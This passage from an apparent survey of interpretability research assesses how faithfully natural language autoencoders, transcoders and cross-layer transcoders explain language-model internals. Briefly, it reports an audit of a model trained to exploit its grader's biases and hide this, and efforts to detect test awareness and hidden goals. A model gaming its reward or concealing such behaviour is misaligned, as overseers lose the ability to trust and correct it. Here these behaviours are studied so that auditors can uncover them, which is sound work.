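These examples show that the score can fail as a test of truth, but not how often it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much the error rose. Deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy in individual texts. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text tend to be closer to its content, so this result could occur even if the score isn't sensitive to truth itself. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the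 input text, not what the network was doing with it.

### Useful descriptions with many false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLAs confabulate details that aren't in the text. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting claims more when they recur at several token positions. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details.

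*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model that read only the description answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

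| Target network | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave names such as Kristopher Ellis. A description like this is enough to pick the right continuation from ten, even though it doesn't reveal the real name. The last column may overstate the errors somewhat, because a true claim about the network's plans would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention them.

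When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant. Better reconstruction didn't make the claims more accurate in either study.

Squared error can also fail to reward true information. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the best guess of length 1 has an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly narrows this to "left or right" still leaves an average of zero, so the error stays at 2. Lek and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on how well its description helps remove noise from the activation, which rewards such information. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept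 much of the gain in usefulness, but it still doesn't check the claims against the text.

The warm start also affects how many claims are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

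This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was told to lie. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, reached an R² of 0.67. These results come from one small model and a small training set. Training did remove some irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, probably because a sentence that is the same in every description carries no information about the activation.

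### True claims against nearly identical false ones

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested separately whether descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B identify the right activation and whether their claims are true. Each test used the reconstructor to turn descriptions into vectors and selected the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. The right description was selected in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95% interval for the second result was 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

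The changes in angle explain why. The reconstructed activation was already about 22 degrees from the true one. Changing one claim in the description added 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly paraphrasing the description without changing any claims added 1.78. So rewording a true description lowered its score more than making one of its claims false.

The 60.2% is harder to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that most claims from the released NLA for this network had no support in the text, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims. Such comparisons would push the result towards 50% even for a good test of truth. The small changes in angle don't depend on this assumption.

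Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and found that the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, since the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. But the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the general subject of the text.

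Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts were all known. In all five ordinary runs, the two parts developed private codes like the swapped languages, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use these codes. The larger NLAs show less sign of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little damage to reconstruction, and Denamganaï found the same for most paraphrases. The more common problem in those NLAs seems to be false details that hardly affect the score.

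### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best evidence that the words in a description matter comes from an intervention on the target network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model began the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

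They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the team added the difference, Δ, to the network's own activation at the line break:

h → h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

α is the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. At 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

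The result shows that the reconstructor connects these words to a direction that can control the rhyme. A private code would probably have failed this test. In the example with swapped languages, changing "German" to "French" would push the network towards German.

A successful push doesn't establish that the rest of the description is true. The description also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header that wasn't in the prompt. Both versions contained this error, so most of its effect would cancel when the team subtracted one vector from the other. A successful push also doesn't prove that the model was already using a plan stored at that position, since a large enough push might create one. Šekrst and Geld add that the evidence here came from the network's changed output, not from the reconstruction score.

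Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A different experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit hadn't inserted any odd numbers.

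They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but argue that it could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

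### Corroboration and prediction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In another case, a calculation tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and attribution graphs, which estimate how features contribute to an output, supported this.

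It is harder to check whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. The team compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and pushed activations towards or away from awareness of testing. Mentions of testing in the descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registers how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. They conclude that independent checks are least available for the hidden beliefs and goals that NLAs are most needed to detect. This evidence does not fully support the phrase "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" in the title of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

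NLAs did help in an audit where researchers had planted the answer by training a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the model that graded its responses, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, which agents with SAEs couldn't do reliably.

The results are less encouraging for behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original NLA paper, tested whether AI agents could predict if a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. Agents that could read NLA descriptions predicted such effects no better than agents that saw only the conversation.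 SAEs and a third method that reads activations didn't help either.

The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the changes that affected behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they show up as concepts absent from the prompt, whereas the causes in their test were ordinary parts of it. They tested only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, so NLAs might still help with other kinds of causes.

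## Transcoders that replace a single MLP layer

SAEs and natural language autoencoders are both trained to reconstruct the activation they receive. A transcoder is trained to compute an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it replaces a step of the network's computation. Like an SAE, it can give a wrong account of what an activation contains, but it can also give a wrong account of how the layer got from its input to its output, even when the transcoder's own outputs are nearly right.

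### Connections that don't depend on the input

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method from a suggestion in earlier work. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE, with a ReLU between them, but training compares its output with the layer's output instead of the layer's input x. The loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(sum of the feature activations)

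The transcoder is itself an MLP layer, much wider than the original, with only a few features active on each token.

People who trace circuits like transcoders because they simplify the connections between features. An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, and the strength of this effect changes with the input. Between transcoder features in different layers, the direct contribution of feature i to feature j is

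(activation of i) · (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

Only the first factor depends on the input, since the second is a fixed number computed from the weights. The same calculation works for the vectors that represent single tokens. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could guess that it detects European surnames, mostly Polish ones, without reading any text that activated it.

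They also examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs in splice-in tests.

The fixed numbers come from the transcoder's weights, so they describe the transcoder on every input. They describe the network only if the transcoder's features perform the same computation as the layer, and neither readable features nor a good score when the transcoder replaces the layer establishes that.

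### Token agreement as evidence about features

Researchers still often treat good fit as enough to support claims about mechanism. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that keep notes between conversations. Such a model writes facts to a memory, decides whether to add, update, delete or keep each one, and later reads the memory to answer questions. Mao and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of Qwen-3 models with transcoders, found the ten features that mattered most at each stage, and set them to zero. They compared the resulting change in the probability of the model's chosen token with the change from zeroing ten random features in the same layers.

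In the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.259 for deciding what to do with a fact, but only 0.004 for writing and 0.012 for reading. Writing and reading had clear effects in models with at least 4 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can manage memories before they can reliably extract the facts in them.

Another possibility is that the transcoders for the smallest model divide the writing and reading computations badly. Mao and colleagues reply that the model with transcoders had the same most likely next token as the original on 98.7% of prompts, "ruling out decomposition quality" as an explanation. They used 50 prompts for each of three stages, so this is 148 of 150.

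This agreement is evidence about the features' combined output, but it is little evidence about how the transcoder divides the computation among them. A transcoder that spread the writing computation over 200 features could predict the same tokens, and removing ten of those features might have almost no effect. Mao and colleagues found signs of such spreading in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the effect on writing rose from 0.224 with ten features removed to 0.358 with a hundred. They attribute the spreading to the model, but the transcoder could also be responsible.

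Their replication on Gemma-3 is better evidence because they used transcoders from a different collection and found the same order. In the smaller model, the difference was 0.27 for managing and about 0.05 for the other two stages. They acknowledge that their causal claims depend on how faithfully the transcoders decompose the MLP computation.

*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar test on transcoders in the image generator FLUX.1. It replaces all 32 of the MLP layers it studies and compares the resulting images with the originals. The composition and style stay the same, but fine details differ. The paper calls this end-to-end faithfulness, but the comparison only tests whether the outputs agree.

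### A memory the layer never had

Olah built a small example in which the layer's true computation is known. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU units per coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the layer's own units. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, all equal to the point

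p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

p · ReLU(a·(p·x) − b)

to the output. It is active when the input is close to p, and it outputs a multiple of p. The layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer hadn't.

The sparsity penalty explains why. At p, three of the layer's units are active, one for each coordinate equal to 1, and the memorising feature can reproduce their combined output alone. With a = 1 and b = 2, p·x is 3 at the repeated point, so the feature's activation is 1 and its output is exactly p. This reduces the penalty only if the three ordinary features are inactive at p, and Olah found that training had tilted their directions so that they were. The tilt makes the transcoder less accurate on some other inputs, but it means that one feature is penalised instead of three each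 time p appears. Whether the memorising feature formed depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

Both versions are correct at p, but their Jacobians differ. Looking only at the first three coordinates, each output of the true layer depends on its own input, with a slope of 1. The memorising feature gives every output the value x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, so every output responds equally to every input:

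| | True layer at p | Memorising feature at p |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer returns (1.1, 1, 1) and the memorising feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A researcher who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the first output is large partly because of the second and third inputs, which the layer ignores when it computes that output.

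Olah describes the note as preliminary, and the example has only one layer. The problem is likely to occur in language models too, because their training text contains many repeated passages. The models probably do memorise some of these, in which case a memorising feature would be correct. If a transcoder has a feature for a famous quotation, a researcher can't tell from the transcoder's fit whether the network memorised the quotation or only the transcoder did.

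### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah suggests adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty at p is 6.

The proposal has a theoretical motivation. The most direct way to study a layer's mechanism is to look at its weights, but many sets of weights describe the same layer. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. Neither change affects the Jacobian of a ReLU layer, which is the sum, over active neurons, of the product of each neuron's output weights and input weights. Jacobians measured across many inputs also carry information about which neurons are active together.

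Computing it in full is expensive. A layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian with about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah therefore uses a random vector v and penalises

‖J_MLP·v − J_TC·v‖²

These products can be computed efficiently during training without constructing either Jacobian. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared length of the difference between the two products equals the full penalty. In the example, the difference between the Jacobians maps v to (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂), up to sign. Each entry has an expected square of 2, so the total is 6, as before.

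With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared. The ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly tilted, so the repair wasn't complete.

A transcoder can also correct its Jacobian with features that add very little to the sparsity penalty. Suppose it needs a slope of 1 at x₁ = 1. It could use a feature with the activation ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) and an output weight of 0.01. The slope is 100 × 0.01 = 1, but the activation is only 0.01 and the contribution to the output is 0.0001. A penalty on the size of activations hardly affects this feature, so the transcoder can use such features to correct its Jacobian while some other feature still produces the output. Olah saw this happen in transcoders. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features penalises these features more, and Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

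Even a genuine exact match to the MLP layer's Jacobian might be undesirable. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also help represent others, which is called superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction of response for that feature and nine weak ones for other features that share the neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all ten directions would be modelling side effects of superposition, so Olah wants transcoders to match the Jacobian better but not perfectly.

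The Jacobian also can't distinguish two ways of computing the same function. The absolute value of x can also be computed as 2·ReLU(x) − x, which uses one ReLU unit and a direct copy of the input. Some transcoders have such a direct path, so one of them could match the layer's outputs and slopes at every input while using different steps.

### Features that copy single neurons

Olah's example had a known answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same kind of disagreement in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Two of these transcoders write to several layers. They compared each transcoder feature with the neurons of the layer it imitates. These models use gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly positive or negative, so they treated each sign as a separate unit with its own input direction. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder direction is similar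 to a neuron's input direction and its decoder direction is similar to the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must be above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than the others. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of one transcoder's features and 63.8% of its activity. With the threshold at 0.7, their average share of activity over the second half of the network ranged from 14% to 59% across models. Their share was usually lower in early layers.

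Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two matrices are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05.

A score of 0.3 is low for a surrogate that people use to explain how a layer responds to its input. Some of the shortfall could be the blur that Olah expects from superposition. But in the late layers of six Gemma transcoders, replacing the transcoder's active features with the same number of the layer's own most active neurons raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2, so the transcoders also miss structure that a sparse description can capture. The neurons have an advantage because the layer's Jacobian is a sum that includes theirs. Likewise, a feature that copies a neuron's weights will almost automatically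 agree somewhat with the layer, so it is more informative that the remaining features add little.

### Which features recur across training runs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also applied Paulo and Belrose's test of SAEs to transcoders, counting the features that recur when only the random starting weights change. For the TopK design, their counts imply the following shares:

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
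|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

The encoder directions of the other features also tended to stay close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with nearly zero for neuron features. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that SAE features behave similarly.

When the encoder started at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either dictionary, although the two decompose the layer's computation differently.

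JumpReLU transcoders gave different results. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred across runs, but there were only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the recurring features were therefore not copies of individual neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are. In the one JumpReLU run whose starting weights they had saved, most of the active features had also moved far from those weights. Their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer is well supported for TopK transcoders but not for transcoders in general.

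*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why such features are hard to interpret. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it replaces, so its features don't correspond to particular weights in the network. This makes it difficult to predict how editing those weights would change the network's behaviour, or how the network will behave on other kinds of text. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the network's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals.

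### Worse reconstruction with better predictions

If the layer's neurons explain so much of what transcoders get right, a researcher could skip the transcoder and keep only the most active neurons on each token. In Gemma 3 4B this fails at first. The pruned layers' squared error exceeds the variance of the output, and the network's predictions change greatly. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output.

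With this correction, replacing the MLP layers with pruned neurons caused less KL divergence than replacing them with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs substantially better. Adding more terms to the correction improved reconstruction but did not lower the KL divergence. The pattern was similar in other models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn doesn't matter to the network's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons, though, because the linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence, which isn't in the standard transcoder loss. Still, ranking these surrogates by reconstruction error can give the opposite order to ranking them by their effect on predictions.

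Another test used addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier researchers had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing those neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for the same layer, 87 features wrote to the same directions, and removing all of them cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 features most closely aligned with neurons cut accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

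Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 to be artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups did much more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may be a backup that matters only when the 63 are gone, a possibility that testing each group separately can't rule out.

### What transcoders add

Transcoders also have advantages over neurons. In the probing results, they captured word pairs that no neuron represented clearly. Their features are easier to interpret over a wide range of activation strengths.

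A transcoder can combine neurons usefully, as in the translation of the Russian word for "red". In Gemma 3 4B, three neurons in layer 22 responded to the word, but none was specific to "red". One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had features whose most strongly activating examples all contained "red". The decoder direction of one feature had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the best single neuron and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four. This feature may represent something the network uses, since the neurons in the sum together point to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as a single case and are unsure how far the network represents such features.

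Transcoders also have an advantage over SAEs. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on any token. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, giving each model the correct number of features and the correct number of active features.

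| Surrogate | Normalised squared error | Average cosine with the true output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder was better on both measures, and the ranking held for other designs and levels of sparsity. But a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder had the right size and form to copy the layer almost exactly. Its directions were therefore only roughly right on average, even with an error of 1%.

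### When only some layers are replaced

A transcoder can also be checked by running it alongside different parts of the original network. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* does this for a pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained to reason at length. A transcoder adapter models only the difference between their MLP layers:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

Describing the difference takes fewer features than describing a whole layer. The adapters used an average of 0.1 to 10 features per token in each layer, whereas ordinary transcoders typically use 20 to 200.

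All 28 layers have an adapter, and because the adapters are trained together, errors in different layers could cancel. For example, if two layers should each add 1 to some quantity but their surrogates add 1.1 and 0.9, the final result is right when both surrogates are in place and wrong when only one is. The paper therefore replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer, and measured the KL divergence from the reasoning model. The divergence was always smaller than when all the layers were replaced, so there was no sign that later adapters were cancelling the errors of earlier ones.

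This depended on the bridging penalty, which trains the adapters to work when activations pass from one model to the other partway through. Without it, the squared error of the hidden activations stayed low, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when the final layers were replaced. Those adapters had probably learned to work with the slightly wrong activations of earlier adapters and now received the correct ones. Low error at every layer therefore didn't guarantee that each adapter could replace its own layer. The penalty covers only arrangements with a single switch between the two models, out of about 268 million ways to mix original and replaced layers in a 28-layer model.

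The paper also used the adapters to form a hypothesis, which it tested on the reasoning model itself. The paper traced hesitation words such as "wait" to two groups of features, together 2.4% of the total. One group promotes hesitation words, and the other responds to fixed formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both groups from the adapters cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens. Part of this drop is expected, since the first group was chosen for promoting such words.

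Adding the features to a model without adapters was more informative. This model combined the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers, and almost never hesitated without them. The formatting features alone raised the rate of "wait" to 0.2 per thousand tokens and the hesitation features alone raised it to 1.5, but both together raised it to 8.2, so the two groups interact.

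Suppressing the same features at half strength in the reasoning model shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy. At full strength, the model's text became incoherent. The paper suggests that the features receive somewhat different inputs in the reasoning model than they did in training.

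## Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

To trace a whole behaviour, researchers have to chain transcoders from many layers. The same concept often appears repeatedly along the chain, because each layer's transcoder needs its own feature for it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single model whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. This makes the traced circuits shorter, but it also lets a CLT skip steps that the network carries out.

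### One feature, many outputs

A CLT has a set of features for each layer. A feature at layer k reads the residual stream there and has a separate decoder vector for layer k and for every layer after it. The CLT's version of an MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all the features at or before that layer write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ)·a_k, summed over k ≤ ℓ

Here a_k lists the activations of the features at layer k. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

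λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

The sum is over all features, w_i is feature i's decoder vectors for all the layers joined end to end, and c is a constant. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count for strongly active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

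### An exact fit on one prompt

Replacing all of a network's MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The mismatches occur partly because errors accumulate from layer to layer, as they did when linear maps replaced several layers at once.

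A model that disagrees with the original this often can't explain a particular answer reliably. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original network on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the sizes by which its normalisation steps divide.
2. Hold both fixed at these values.
3. At every layer and token, compute the CLT's error, y − ŷ, where y is the true MLP output.
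4. Add this error back as a constant.

Each layer's output is then

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

so the local replacement model matches the original exactly. The match holds whatever ŷ is. A CLT with no active features would also match, because the error terms would supply the entire output. The exact fit is therefore no evidence that the CLT has the right features. It also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because the error terms come from that prompt.

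### Reading an attribution graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effects between features are linear, and researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of an edge between two features much as Dunefsky and colleagues did for single-layer transcoders, but they add up the effects of all the first feature's decoder vectors that write to layers before the second feature, including effects that the frozen attention heads carry forward. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar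 roles.

Because the fit is exact, the graph is better judged by how much of it depends on error terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error term.

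Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates B, and B promotes the answer, and 20% of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error term. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. On one real prompt, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, had scores of 0.78 and 0.37, respectively.

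Freezing attention also hides part of the mechanism. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features for the token after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation affected the attention pattern, which was frozen.

### Predicted and observed effects

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original network. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72.

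They also perturbed the original network and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement became much worse over further layers. Larger CLTs, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

Some of the agreement is nearly automatic. If a graph has an edge from A to B, removing A almost has to change B, because the experiment uses the same frozen attention and weights that produced the edge. Checking whether the change in B then changes C is a stronger test, because that effect depends on the original network's MLP layers. The correlation of 0.72 includes both direct and indirect effects, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict the indirect ones.

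### From Austin to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Haiku, reports the best-known success. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised direct link between the two cities. The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

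Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before testing them. Suppressing the "Dallas" group in Haiku weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly affected the "Texas" group. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. With these changes, Haiku output "Sacramento".

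Šekrst and Geld object that such a graph explains the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful. The swap partly answers this objection because it changed the original model's output, which the setup didn't guarantee. If Haiku had used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California shouldn't have produced the capital of California. This is good evidence that Haiku represents the state and uses it to choose the capital. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers from several organisations, found both routes in Gemma 2 2B as well.

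The evidence for the rest of the graph is weaker. These experiments change whole groups of features, often by much more than their normal activations, and Ameisen and colleagues usually report results for the choice of layers that gave the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse, because the graph also predicts the effect of each feature at each layer. The Dallas prompt is also a selected example, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

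### A lookup table in place of two steps

*Circuit Tracing* gives an example of how a CLT might go wrong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. The CLT replaced the repeated "Copenhagen" features with first-layer features, so this interaction disappeared from its graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the network really uses this interaction, but they couldn't check whether it does.

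Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network whose steps they knew. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

When a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the other is 0. When they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. The second layer has one neuron:

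i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the intermediate results don't overlap with the inputs or the output.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected a false XOR and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

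The CLT is therefore a lookup table from inputs to answers. According to its graph, the inputs determine i directly and the second layer adds nothing. But the network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data captured this dependence, with second-layer features that take input only from e, f, g and h.

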